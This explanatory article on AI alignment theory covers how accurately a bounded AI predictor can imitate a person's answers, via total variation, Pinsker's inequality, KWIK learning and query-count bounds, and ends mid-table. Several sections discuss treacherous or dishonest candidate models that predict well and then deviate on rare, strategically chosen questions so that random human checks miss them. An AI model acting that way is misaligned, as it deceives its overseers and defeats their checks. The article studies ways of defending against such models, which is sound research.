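# Predicting a person's answers with a limited AI model: what accuracy to expect

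## What it means to predict a person within epsilon

A person might answer the same question in more than one way, so the natural output for an AI system that predicts their answers is a list of possible answers with a probability for each. Work on such predictors draws on statistics, learning theory (the mathematics of how much data a learner needs) and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as their operators intend).

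In 2016 Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how well an AI system with limited abilities can predict a person. Her short answer was that, on any question, the system should come within a small error ε (epsilon) of "some pretty good prediction" of the person. She later added a note to the same text calling that picture sketchy. Both the claim and the note depend on how one measures the error and which prediction one measures it from.

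### Why researchers wanted predicted answers

The motive was to save human attention. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose proposals Taylor was working through, described the problem in *Human in the counterfactual loop*. Suppose an autonomous system buys any asset whose expected price is higher tomorrow than today. This simple rule will sometimes fail. The asset may be frozen, or the purchase may cause ethical or legal problems, and nobody can list every such exception beforehand. A person who checked each trade would notice many of them, but people are slow and their time is expensive.

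Christiano proposed that whenever the system needs feedback, it consult a person with a small probability, say 0.001% (one case in 100,000). The person may respond long after the decision. In every case, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted. The rare consultations supply training data, keep the person in practice, and give the predictor an actual experiment to predict.

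The idea had attractions besides saving time. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an overseer named Hugh has only a hypothetical role in rating each action, so he can oversee many agents at once, and an agent can act on what he would conclude after thinking for longer than would be practical if he made the decision himself. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) considered turning the idea into a general objective for an AI system: "do what a trusted human would have done".

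Christiano argued that, with a strong predictor, any failure of such a system is either an error of the predictor or a failure that would also have happened under real human oversight. Because this argument relies heavily on the predictor, Taylor and colleagues asked how to train one so that some statistical guarantee covers its answers. In their formal version of the problem, a system receives a question in ordinary language, has a large record of one person's answers to earlier questions, and must output the sort of answer that person would give. They wanted the system to make no significant mistakes after a certain period. As far as they knew, nobody had yet worked out which human imitation tasks allow any kind of guarantee.

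They also doubted that imitation would work for difficult tasks. To imitate an engineer designing a new type of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to learn than engineering. A later essay on Christiano's programme, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, summarises the appeal of approval-directed agents (they would not lie to their supervisors, because the supervisors would not want them to) but warns that the idea is much less simple than it sounds. These objections concern the use of predicted answers. The narrower question of how accurate the predictions can be remains however the objections are resolved.

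### The person, the predictor and the candidates

H denotes the person, and H(x) denotes the person's true distribution over answers to the question x. If x is "Do you approve this purchase?" and the person would say yes seven times in ten, then H(x) puts 0.7 on yes and 0.3 on no. Taylor treated H as a random function from text strings to text strings and offered quantum uncertainty as one source of the randomness. Mood, attention and the order of the questions would be other sources. The predictor's stated distribution over the same answers is Ĥ(x), read "H hat".

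Taylor's *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, an earlier proposal, starts with a collection of predictors. One is good and the others may be "arbitrarily evil", but the builder doesn't know which is which. Each predictor is a candidate, or an "expert" in learning theory, whatever its quality. A learner given K candidates must learn to predict almost as well as the good one.

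In Taylor's 2016 set-up, a candidate is a probability distribution over complete persons (whole functions H), not just a table of forecasts. One candidate might put half its probability on investors who refuse every purchase made with borrowed money and half on investors who do not mind borrowing. After a single refusal, Bayes' rule shifts that candidate's probability towards the first kind, and its forecasts for other questions about debt shift accordingly. The candidate's distribution before any data is its prior. The prior is correct if the real person is in effect a random draw from it.

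The Bayes-optimal prediction is the one you get by updating a correct prior on all the data, with no limit on computation. No method that has only the same data can do better on average. Every system people can build is a bounded predictor, meaning it has a fixed limit on computation, so it cannot in general predict as well.

### How far apart two distributions are

Total variation distance compares two distributions P and Q over the same set of answers. Take the difference in probability for each answer, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the sum:

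TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

If the person says yes with probability 0.70 and the predictor gives 0.65, the probabilities differ by 0.05 for yes and 0.05 for no, and the distance is 0.05. The distance always lies between 0 (identical distributions) and 1 (no answer in common). It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, where an event is any set of answers. This property makes the measure useful for oversight. If a system consults one prediction and uses a fixed rule to decide whether to buy, replacing one distribution with another at distance 0.05 changes the chance of a purchase by at most five percentage points, whatever the rule.

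In her post, Taylor wrote the unhalved sum, or L1 norm, but called it total variation. The L1 norm is twice the total variation distance, so an L1 error below 0.10 means a total variation distance below 0.05. If ε limits the halved sum, as is usual, her formula is twice as strict as it needs to be.

For free-text answers, total variation distance counts any difference in wording as a different answer. If the person always writes "Yes, go ahead" and the predictor always produces "Yes. Go ahead.", the distance between the two distributions is 1, even though the answers mean the same thing. Sorting the answers into classes first (approve, refuse, ask for more information) reduces the distance to 0 in this example, and sorting can never increase it. The meaning of ε therefore depends on which answers are counted as the same.

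We can observe only a person's answers, not H(x) itself, so we usually score a predicted distribution by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that occurred. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A predictor that gave the actual answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Over many answers, a predictor that states H(x) exactly has the lowest possible average loss, which is still above zero unless the person always gives the same answer. For the person who says yes 70% of the time, this minimum is 0.611 nats, while a predictor that puts 0.65 on yes averages 0.616.

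The small difference between those two averages, the excess log loss, carries the information about distance. Pinsker's inequality makes the link:

TV ≤ √(excess log loss ÷ 2)

An excess of 0.005 nats per question guarantees an ε of at most √0.0025 = 0.05. The bound is close to exact in cases like this one, where a true distance of 0.05 corresponds to an excess of 0.0056 nats. Taylor's claim depends on a version of the inequality that replaces H(x) with the Bayes-optimal prediction, which holds if the prior is correct and we average over the people the prior allows.

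Pinsker's inequality uses excess log loss to bound total variation distance, but not the reverse. Suppose a person gives some answer 1% of the time and the predictor gives it a probability of one in a million. The distance is about 0.01, well within 0.05, yet the excess log loss is 0.08 nats, sixteen times the figure above. When a predictor is close in total variation but scores badly on log loss, the reason is always that it rated some answer as far too unlikely.

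A predictor with a small average excess can also be badly wrong on single questions. An average excess of 0.005 nats over many questions limits only the average distance, to 0.05. Suppose a predictor is perfect on 99 questions out of 100, and on the remaining one it gives a 73% chance of yes when the person says yes 25% of the time. The distance on that question is 0.48, yet the average excess over the hundred is still just under 0.005. Taylor's claim was about any question x, which is much stronger than a claim about the average. Christiano gave a reason to want the stronger form in *Active learning for opaque predictors*. He imagined a predictor that assigns equal probability to the intended model of the world and a hostile hypothesis. The two disagree only in a very small number of strategically chosen situations, so a test on typical questions would hardly detect the difference.

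### Spread, ignorance and the predictor's own error

A prediction can differ from a person's answer for largely unrelated reasons, and a single accuracy figure combines them.

One is the variation in the person's own answers. Suppose again that someone says yes 70% of the time, with each answer an independent draw. A predictor that always guesses yes matches the actual answer 70% of the time. A perfect sampler, which draws from the person's exact distribution, matches when both say yes (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both say no (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), for a total of 58%. The person, asked the question again, would also match their earlier answer only 58% of the time. Yet the guesser's total variation distance from the person is 0.3, and the sampler's is 0. Log loss also favors the sampler, because the guesser gives "no" a probability of zero and so incurs an infinite loss the first time the person says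 no. A builder who wants the single most likely answer may reasonably prefer the guesser, but match rate is the wrong measure for someone who wants a stand-in for the person.

Ignorance is another source of mismatch. Suppose Bob's favourite colour is one of four, and the data contains no evidence about which. Bob would say green every time, but the Bayes-optimal prediction puts 0.25 on each colour. It is 0.75 too low on green and 0.25 too high on each of the other three, so its distance from H(x) is half of 1.5, or 0.75. A more capable model with the same data would have no basis for a better prediction. Christiano argues in *Active learning for opaque predictors* that even an ideal prediction algorithm would make errors, because past observations do not generally determine the next one.

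Information can reduce a predictor's ignorance even if it isn't an answer to the same question. Learning that Bob dislikes red leaves three colours at one third each and reduces the distance to 0.67. Christiano's *Human in the counterfactual loop* gives the example of a person who says "Please be careful with those boxes". Anyone who hears this can predict, without needing examples of dropped boxes, that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them.

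The ε claim limits only the remaining error, which is the predictor's distance from the best prediction the data allow. Bob's case shows how loosely this error is related to the predictor's distance from the truth.

| Probabilities the predictor states | Distance from the best prediction | Distance from H(x), if Bob's colour is green |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 on each colour | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.28 on green, 0.24 on each other colour | 0.03 | 0.72 |
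| 0.28 on red, 0.24 on each other colour | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| 1 on green | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 on red | 0.75 | 1 |

The first three rows satisfy an ε of 0.05. The fourth fails, although its prediction is exactly right, because the data didn't support it, and equally confident predictions from the same data would be wrong in three cases out of four. In general, a prediction's distance from the person is at most ε plus the distance due to missing evidence, so in Bob's case an ε of 0.05 allows a distance of up to 0.80. A small ε means that the predictor has made nearly full use of the evidence. The builder has to check separately whether the evidence was enough for the purpose, and ask Bob if it was not.

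A predictor's output may not show whether its error comes from missing information or limited computation. For example, a person with a suitable program might be asked for the last digit of the ten-billionth prime number. The digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the person will give the correct one. A predictor without time to compute it may assign 0.25 to each, as with Bob's colours, and again be 0.75 from H(x). That prediction was Bayes-optimal for Bob's colours, but here it is also 0.75 from the Bayes-optimal prediction, because unlimited computation would determine the digit.

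### What one answer can reveal

Total variation has a further meaning, which explains why anyone would settle for "within ε" instead of asking for an exact match. Suppose an answer came either from distribution P or from distribution Q, with equal odds beforehand, and a judge must say which after seeing it once. The best rule is to name whichever distribution gave that answer the higher probability. If the two are ε apart, this rule is right with probability

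(1 + ε) / 2

To see why, let A be the set of answers that are more likely under P than under Q. The judge guesses P when the answer is in A and Q otherwise, so the chance of being right is ½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)). This equals ½ plus half of P(A) − Q(A), and for this choice of A, P(A) − Q(A) is the total variation distance. With the 70% and 65% figures, the judge guesses the first distribution on a yes and the second on a no, and is right 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

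So one human answer gives very little evidence about which of two nearby candidates is better. A learner needs many answers to tell them apart, and it needs more as ε gets smaller.

How well a judge does also depends on what the judge knows. If the predictor guesses evenly among four colours, a friend who knows that Bob's colour is green will attribute every "green" to Bob and every other colour to the machine, and will be right 87.5% of the time. A stranger who has only the predictor's data can do no better than chance. Taylor's claim, if it holds, limits how well the stranger can do, but not the friend. A judge who has the same information as the predictor and sees one answer would then be able to tell Ĥ from the best prediction at most (1 + ε)/2 of the time.

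The judge's ability also matters. Taylor and colleagues discussed training an imitator against a second system that tries to tell the imitator's answers from the human's. They pointed out that if the second system understands grammar but not content, the imitator will learn only to produce grammatical answers. A judge's success rate gives a lower bound on ε but no upper bound. If a judge is right 60% of the time, the two distributions are at least 0.20 apart, but if a weak judge is right 50% of the time, they could still be any distance apart.

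### The 2016 claim and the later note

Taylor considered the single question as a simpler part of a larger one, which was how well a limited AI system could predict HCH ("humans consulting HCH", a person who answers questions with the help of copies of the same arrangement). Her argument assumes K candidates, one of which is correct in the sense that the real person is a draw from its prior. Questions arrive one at a time, and for each one the learner either makes a prediction or queries the person for the real answer. With high probability, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning keeps every prediction within ε of what the correct candidate would predict from the data so far. The number of queries grows roughly as K/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

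A learner that keeps changing is not yet a fixed function Ĥ. Taylor therefore assumed a further stage, in which the builders look for questions on which the learner would still make a query, obtain the answers, and continue until they find no more. The final learner is Ĥ. On this account, the "pretty good prediction" comes from the correct candidate, which is Bayes-optimal. The statement about limited AI therefore relies on a standard that assumes no such limits.

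She conceded in the original text that its assumptions were sketchy, above all the assumption that one candidate is correct, but she expected the basic picture to hold anyway. Taylor and colleagues had the same reservation about KWIK learning in general. They called it a strong assumption that one of the hypotheses is correct, with probabilities that are always well calibrated, which KWIK learning requires for its useful guarantees.

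The later note withdrew the expectation that the picture would survive, for two reasons. The first was sample complexity, the number of human answers a learner needs before the guarantee applies, which Taylor had examined separately. If a person can't give that many answers in a lifetime, the guarantee is useless for saving that person's time. The number needed depends on K, on ε and on how much the candidates disagree, so one can at least try to calculate whether it is that large.

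The second reason was that the argument needs a Bayes-optimal candidate, and no bounded reasoner is Bayes-optimal. Taylor illustrated the danger with an adversarial candidate that concentrates its computation on some subset of questions and predicts unusually well there. If the learner scores its candidates on those questions, it will discard the other candidates, including any that would predict better on all the remaining questions. She wrote that she did not know what kind of analysis could recover the ε result.

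This second doubt is more serious. Needing many human answers doesn't change the target, and better methods might reduce the number needed. Without a Bayes-optimal candidate, the definition of distance and Pinsker's inequality still hold, but there is no fixed prediction from which to measure "within ε". We therefore have to define a pretty good prediction for a predictor that cannot compute the best one.

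## Estimating how many human answers are needed

Taylor's doubt about sample complexity concerns how many questions the person must answer before the predictor is reliably within ε of the correct candidate. We assume for now that one of the candidates is correct. With ten candidates, nine answers are enough if the person always answers a question the same way, but tens of thousands may be needed if the person's answers vary.

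### One checked answer a day

Christiano posed an early version of the problem. A system answers N = 100,000 questions a day, and a person has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad unless all 100,000 predictions are acceptably good. He asked how few bad days one could guarantee.

He assumed that a good-enough prediction method exists, and that the system has a predictor whose total log loss over any sequence of human answers is at most R = 10 bits higher than that method's. (One bit is 0.69 nats.) The questions come from the same distribution every day. A day is good if the predictor's expected loss over all of that day's questions is less than one bit above the good-enough method's.

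The obvious policy is to check a random question each day. On a bad day, the predictor's expected excess loss over the 100,000 questions is at least one bit, so its expected excess loss on a random question is at least 1/100,000 of a bit. This loss counts against the total of 10 bits, so there can be up to 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days, or more than 2,700 years.

Christiano did not think any strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 answers. There could be 1,024 equally likely models of the person that agree on nearly everything, except that each predicts something unusual on one question of its own. If model 600 is the true one, the predictor gets question 600 wrong, because the other 1,023 models outweigh it there. Asking the person any other question eliminates only one model, so in the worst case the right question comes last, after about 1,000 days. The predictor still never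 falls more than 10 bits behind the true model, because it gave that model a starting weight of 1/1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰. In general, the lower bound on answers is the smaller of 2ᴿ and N.

A predictor that keeps an explicit list of hypotheses can reach this floor. Each day, the system can ask the person the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. If at least one thousandth of the hypotheses are good enough, standard techniques then limit the bad days to 1,000.

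Many predictors have no such list. The predictor's own estimates of its loss can't replace it, because a large loss may only mean that the person's answer was hard for anyone to predict. The useful quantity is how much larger the predictor's loss is than the good method's, and Christiano saw no clear way to estimate that from the predictor alone. He left the problem open and said he would be very happy with any bound that did not grow with N.

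The wish makes sense given the case that interested him most, in which N is enormous. A person who wants to know how many prime numbers have 100 binary digits might ask the system how many of them begin with 10. To answer that, the system's model of the person might generate two narrower questions, how many begin with 100 and how many with 101, and so on for longer prefixes. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 binary digits, each with its own question. One absurd answer about a long prefix can spoil the total, and random checks would almost never find it.

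### Waiting for the question to arrive

Searching for disagreements can be dangerous. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* points out that a hostile candidate could disagree with the good one on some strange question, and the system would then ask the person that question, with bad results. The article *reliable prediction*, on when to trust a predictor's output, describes a milder problem that can arise even without hostility. A learner that picks its own questions may ask the person "weird" ones instead of informative ones. One remedy is to draw the questions from a realistic model of what people ask.

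In Taylor's 2015 refinement, the system no longer chooses questions but takes them as they arrive, answering each one before it sees the next. If the candidates that have scored well so far disagree significantly about a question, the system asks the person, outputs the person's answer, and scores every candidate by how well it predicted that answer. Otherwise, it outputs the prediction that the high-scoring candidates share. Taylor hoped to prove that the number of times the system asks the person would be not much more than proportional to the number of candidates.

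Under this scheme, a bad candidate cannot design a question and have it put to the person. At most, it can wait to disagree until a particular question comes up naturally, and Taylor thought such a question was unlikely to be harmful if the rest of the system is sound.

The drawback is that Taylor's system may have to stop and wait for an answer at a bad moment, while Christiano's person answers one question a day at leisure. She suggested predicting which questions will come up and asking the contentious ones early. The search for these questions should not look inside the candidates or go through a huge number of possibilities, because a stronger search could find exactly the sort of question that a hostile candidate had prepared.

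### Predict or ask

Taylor noted that her scheme resembles KWIK learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh (*Knows What It Knows*, 2008) designed for learners whose behaviour affects which data they see. A run of KWIK learning goes as follows.

1. The learner receives a list of hypotheses, an allowed error ε and an allowed chance of failure δ (delta). An adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis from the list.
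2. The adversary picks any question it likes.
3. The learner either makes a prediction or outputs the symbol ⊥, meaning "I don't know".
4. If the learner predicts and is more than ε from the truth, the whole run is a failure. If it outputs ⊥, it sees the answer.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. A KWIK learner must keep the chance of a failed run below δ and the number of times it outputs "I don't know" within a fixed limit.

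Two older standards are each weaker than KWIK learning in one respect. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning gives the learner a batch of answered questions, then tests it on more questions from the same distribution. Mistake-bound learning lets an adversary pick the questions but allows the learner a limited number of errors. KWIK learning combines PAC learning's ban on errors with mistake-bound learning's adversarial questions, so it suits someone who must avoid every bad purchase and does not know what future purchases will look like.

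A KWIK learner, which may not guess, can need a very large number of human answers. Suppose a person approves a purchase only if it meets every condition in some unknown subset of n conditions. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure, and it will be wrong at most n + 1 times. Li and colleagues show that the number of questions a KWIK learner may have to ask grows as 2 to the power n/2. With 40 conditions, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may have to ask on the order of a million questions.

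If the person's answers are deterministic and the list of candidates is short, the learner can compare the predictions of all remaining candidates on each question. If they agree, it outputs their prediction, which must be right because the true candidate is among them. If they disagree, it asks the person and removes the candidates that the answer contradicts. Each query removes at least one candidate, so with K candidates the learner makes at most K − 1 queries.

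Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One of its ten patrons starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. There are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so 89 evenings of observation are enough to predict every other evening. A learner that memorised what happened with each group of patrons might need to see all 1,024 groups.

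A single answer no longer settles anything when the person's answers vary. To estimate the probability that someone says yes to one fixed question, with independent answers, Li and colleagues require

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

answers. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 that comes to 1,060. (A real person who heard the same question 1,060 times would not answer independently, so the figure makes more sense as a count over many similar questions.)

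For a list of k candidates, the method asks for a human answer whenever two predictions differ by more than a set threshold, then compares the candidates' total squared errors on those queries. It needs on the order of (k/ε²) ln(k/δ) answers. If the candidates are learners that sometimes output "I don't know", the answers they need are additional.

### Where K/ε² comes from

Li and colleagues proved this bound for yes/no answers. If log loss replaces squared error, a bound of the same form applies to answers of any kind and to candidates like Taylor's, whose forecasts change as data comes in.

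The learner keeps a list of remaining candidates and tracks each one's total log loss on the queried questions. If all their forecasts for a question are within ε of each other, the learner can issue any of them, because the correct candidate is on the list and its forecast is within ε of the one issued. Otherwise, the learner asks for the human's answer.

When two surviving candidates disagree by more than ε on a query, at least one of them is more than ε/2 from the correct forecast. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the two candidates put the chance of yes at 0.60 and 0.72, at least one is off by 0.06 or more. By Pinsker's inequality, that candidate's expected log loss on the query is higher than the correct candidate's by at least 2 × (ε/2)² = ε²/2 nats. Its expected losses on other queries cannot offset this excess, because no forecast has a lower expected log loss than the correct one.

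The learner drops a candidate when its total log loss exceeds another survivor's by ln(K/δ) nats. At ε²/2 nats per query, a wrong candidate reaches that deficit after about 2 ln(K/δ)/ε² queries. There are K − 1 wrong candidates, and in the worst case each query hurts only one of them, which gives

number of queries ≈ 2 (K − 1) ln(K/δ) / ε²

This is the same as Taylor's K/ε² except for the logarithm. Actual losses fluctuate around their averages, so a strict guarantee requires a somewhat larger constant, and the formula gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

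The learner doesn't know which candidate is correct, so we must also show that it will rarely drop the correct one through bad luck. For any rival, the likelihood ratio is the probability the rival gave to the observed answers divided by the probability the correct candidate gave them. This ratio starts at 1, and its logarithm is how much lower the rival's total log loss is than the correct candidate's.

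Suppose the correct forecast for the next question is 70% yes and the rival's is 65%. A yes multiplies the ratio by 0.65/0.70, or 0.93, and a no multiplies it by 0.35/0.30, or 1.17. The average multiplier is

0.70 × (0.65/0.70) + 0.30 × (0.35/0.30) = 0.65 + 0.35 = 1

The correct probabilities cancel, leaving the rival's probabilities, which sum to 1. This holds for any question with any number of possible answers. (If the rival puts some probability on answers that the correct candidate rules out, the average is below 1, which is worse for the rival.) A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's fortune in a game with fair odds.

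By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts such a game with one pound and cannot go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 pounds. Likewise, a rival's likelihood ratio has at most a δ/K chance of ever reaching K/δ, the level at which the learner would drop the correct candidate. Over all K − 1 rivals, these chances add up to less than δ. The limits hold even if an adversary chooses the questions and the timing, because it must choose before the person answers.

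The cancellation requires a candidate with the true probabilities. Li and colleagues left the case without one as an open problem.

### From formula to working days

For a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives these numbers of queries.

| Candidates (K) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,400 | 49,700 | 1.24 million |
| 100 | 182,000 | 729,000 | 18.2 million |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million | 9.2 million | 230 million |

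A person who answers one question a minute for eight hours a day would need 104 working days to give 49,700 answers. At Christiano's rate of one a day, it would take 136 years. With a thousand candidates and ε = 0.05, even answering one question a minute would take about 77 years of full-time work, so Taylor's worry about sample complexity is justified for a single person when the list of candidates is long. By contrast, lowering the chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% with ten candidates increases the number of answers needed by only two thirds.

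These are worst cases, and the real number can be much smaller for two reasons. First, the same query can give evidence against several wrong candidates. If every query does so for all nine at once, 5,500 answers are enough at ε = 0.05 instead of 49,700. Second, some disagreements are large. Suppose the correct candidate is 99% sure of yes and a rival is 99% sure of no. Each yes then puts the rival 4.6 nats further behind, and with ten candidates the learner drops it after two such answers. Nearly all of the answers are needed to rule out candidates whose disagreement stays just over the threshold, as a hostile candidate's would.

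The bound also does not limit when the queries come. A learner could run for years without a query and then need one because the survivors give different answers to a new kind of question. Until only one survivor remains, the learner must also run every survivor on every question, which multiplies the computation by the number of survivors.

A continuum of alternatives is harder to handle than a long list, and a modern language model belongs to one because it is one setting of billions of adjustable numbers. For a simple continuum, forecasts that are a weighted sum of d known features, Li and colleagues cite a bound that grows as d³/ε⁴. With ten features and ε = 0.05, that is already 160 million before constants and logarithms. As *reliable prediction* notes, bounds of this kind are hard to prove for classes more complicated than linear predictors or a small finite list.

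### Counting by prior weight

The formula treats all K candidates alike, whereas a Bayesian learner starts with a prior weight for each hypothesis. Commenting on an imitation learner proposed by the researcher Michael Cohen, Christiano described a case in which implausible hypotheses greatly increase the number of human answers needed, even with low prior weights.

Suppose there are N hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. On each decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. On one decision, the hypothesis that disagrees is the correct one, and on the rest it is a bad one. The learner cannot tell which decision that is, so it has to query the human every time. The number of queries therefore grows as one divided by the prior weight of the correct hypothesis. Christiano thought that weight was probably below 2 to the power −10¹⁴ for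 a detailed model of a human.

Cohen accepted the logic but found the case "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world. He argued that most wrong hypotheses would fail on ordinary observations, such as the text of the paragraph he was writing. If each observation eliminates at least half of the hypotheses that outweigh the truth, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of one over the truth's prior weight. After that, he argued, the danger comes only from hypotheses that can predict well and go wrong deliberately, so it depends on their weight compared with the truth's.

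Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, then sketched an algorithm whose query count depends on that comparison. Here w is a lower limit on the true hypothesis's prior weight, and m is an upper limit on the total prior weight of all malign hypotheses. (Kosoy wrote δ for w and ε for m, but these are unrelated to the chance of failure and the error above.) The sketch assumes that the person is deterministic and that every answer is 0 or 1. The learner starts by discarding all hypotheses with a weight below w.

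For each question, the algorithm adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and, separately, of those that predict 1. If the two totals differ by more than m, or all surviving hypotheses agree, it outputs the answer with the larger total. Otherwise it asks the person.

While the total surviving weight is far above m, a query happens only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half the weight. That can happen roughly log(1/m) times. Once the surviving weight has fallen to about m, it consists of at most m/w hypotheses, since each weighs at least w, and every further query removes at least one. The total is about

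log(1/m) + m/w

If w is one in a billion and m is one in a million, the learner needs about 20 queries in the first phase and at most about 1,000 in the second. A count based on 1/w would allow a billion.

Kosoy's learner gives a weaker guarantee in return. When one side leads by more than m, the learner gives the same answer it would have given with only benign hypotheses, but that answer can still be wrong. Kosoy assumed that these honest errors are safe. She also assumed that asking the person can never turn safe behaviour into unsafe behaviour, and said people should question that assumption.

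Christiano agreed that this settled the query count for Bayesian predictors and deterministic humans. For people whose answers vary, he conjectured a count on the order of (m/w)², because a treacherous hypothesis could then shift the probabilities slightly instead of giving a plainly wrong answer. In the example above, that would mean a million queries instead of a thousand. Kosoy thought varying answers were mostly a technical complication. Another participant was less sure, because a sequence of probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum, so small shifts might keep adding up.

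Both counts depend on the ratio m/w. Christiano gave a significant probability to this ratio being 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more, in which case neither count would be of practical use.

### How long the list must be

A builder with a finite list of models has a similar problem, because the guarantee requires at least one good candidate on the list. The list must be long enough to include a model that stays honest when the questions change from practice ones to ones that people will act on, since that change gives a dishonest model its first reason to deviate. Ten models may therefore be too few, even if all of them have predicted people well through several earlier changes of context. An informal estimate from a conversation among alignment researchers starts with ten as the naive answer.

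The estimate treats honesty as one of the many concepts a model might have as its goal. The author guessed that 10% of human concepts are social, that 5% of those concern cooperation, and that honesty makes up 5% of the cooperation concepts, or 1 in 4,000 of all human concepts. If only 3% of an AI system's concepts mirror human ones, the share falls to about 1 in 133,000. The author admitted that many of the numbers were made up, and concluded that the rarity of honest models is not a fundamental obstacle for anyone willing to collect millions of human answers.

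The estimate of "millions" of queries looks optimistic. With 133,000 candidates, the formula above gives about 1.7 billion queries at ε = 0.05, and the total would fall to millions only if the candidates' disagreements were large or overlapped heavily. According to a reply to the estimate, however, honest models might be simpler than dishonest ones, and less rare than guessed. A dishonest model must already work out the correct prediction to know when to deviate from it, so an honest model is in a sense the same model without the last step. This argument still needed to be made formal.

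### When any acceptable answer will do

All the counts for people whose answers vary assume that the predictor must match the person's probabilities. But someone who asks for a working computer program doesn't care whether the predictor writes each of a million valid versions as often as the person would. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study the easier target of giving any correct answer. The learner sees questions from a fixed distribution, each with one correct answer from a person. Its error is the chance that it answers a new question from that distribution incorrectly.

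The usual approach assumes that the person's way of answering is on a list of K possible answer distributions, and picks the one with the lowest log loss on the data. After m answers, Joshi and colleagues show, its error is at most

6 ln(2K/δ) / m

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a thousand candidates, a 1% chance of failure and an error of 5%, that takes about 1,500 answers. The same theorem also limits the distance between the two distributions, and to bring the average total variation distance below 0.05 it requires about 29,300. KWIK learning's figure for a thousand candidates at ε = 0.05 was 9.2 million.

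Most of the reduction in the number of human answers needed comes from giving up the guarantee on every question. When questions come from a fixed distribution and only the average matters, a candidate that differs from the truth on one rare question barely changes the average, so the number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of K. Settling for an acceptable answer reduces the number by a further factor of twenty.

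Joshi and colleagues then drop the list of answer distributions. They assume only a list of possible rulebooks, each specifying the correct answers to every question, and leave open how the person chooses among those answers. This list can be far shorter. With ten questions and three correct answers to each, a single rulebook is compatible with 282 million different answer patterns, even if the person always picks at random from some subset of the correct answers. Their own learner needs a number of answers proportional to the logarithm of the number of rulebooks, however many correct answers each question has.

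Minimising log loss can fail under this weaker assumption. Suppose there are two rulebooks, one in which 0 is the only correct answer to every question and one in which 0 and 1 are both always correct. The first is true, so the person always answers 0. These answers also fit the second rulebook, so a learner that fits any distribution either rulebook permits can have the lowest possible log loss on the data and still answer 1 to every question it hasn't seen. If questions seldom repeat, its error can be close to 100% however many answers it collects. Log loss rewards matching the person's distribution of answers, and where the list of rulebooks doesn't limit that distribution, a perfect score on past questions is little evidence of accuracy on new ones.

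These results assume that the person's answers are all correct. For a person who sometimes errs, Joshi and colleagues still guarantee an error rate of about 1.5 times the person's own. The easier target suits tasks such as programming or mathematics, where people can agree on what counts as correct. It suits Christiano's asset buyer less well. If a person approves a certain kind of purchase 1% of the time, and both approving and refusing count as acceptable, then a predictor that approves every such purchase has an error rate of zero.

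## Keeping rare harmful answers rare

In total variation distance, an error counts the same whichever answer it falls on. A predictor within ε of the person can therefore put all of ε on one answer that the person almost never gives. Suppose the owner of an automated asset buyer would tell it to transfer all its money to a stranger once in a million questions. With ε = 0.01, a predictor may give that answer a probability of about 1%. Over 10,000 questions, the owner would order 0.01 transfers on average, while such a predictor would order about 100, any one of which is enough to ruin the owner.

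Shrinking ε to one in a million would solve this. But KWIK learning, which either predicts within ε or asks the person, would then need about 124 trillion human answers for ten candidates, according to its formula. Checking the rare answer directly is also slow, because even if the person never orders a transfer, it takes about three million answers to be 95% confident that the chance of one is below one in a million.

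### A ceiling on every answer

Taylor credited Christiano with a different kind of limit. For every answer y,

Ĥ(y) ≤ (1 + ε) × P(y)

where P is the good candidate's prediction. If the good candidate gives the transfer one chance in a million and ε is 0.01, the predictor may give it at most 1.01 chances in a million. Ten thousand questions then produce at most 0.0101 transfers on average. The builder doesn't have to list the harmful answers beforehand, because the limit covers every answer and, by addition, every set of answers.

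The relative bound implies the additive one. The total variation distance is the sum of Ĥ(y) − P(y) over the answers y where Ĥ(y) is larger than P(y). Each difference is at most ε × P(y), and the values of P(y) sum to at most 1, so the distance is at most ε.

The bound prevents extra harmful answers, but it sets no minimum for any answer, so warnings can go missing. If the person replies "Stop, this is a fraud" to 0.5% of questions, a predictor that never gives this reply can still satisfy the bound at ε = 0.01. The bound is also relative to the good candidate's prediction, not to H(x). If the data leave the good candidate with a 1% probability that the person would order the transfer, the predictor may also give the transfer about 1%.

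### Taking the lowest probability

The builder doesn't know which candidate is the good one. Taylor outlines a procedure that takes, for each answer, the lowest probability any credible candidate gives it. These minima usually sum to S, a number below 1, so the predictor divides each by S. The minimum for an answer is never higher than the probability the good candidate gives it, so after the division no answer has more than 1/S times that probability.

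Here are three candidates' predictions for one question to the asset buyer's owner.

| Answer | A | B | C | Lowest | Lowest ÷ 0.992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
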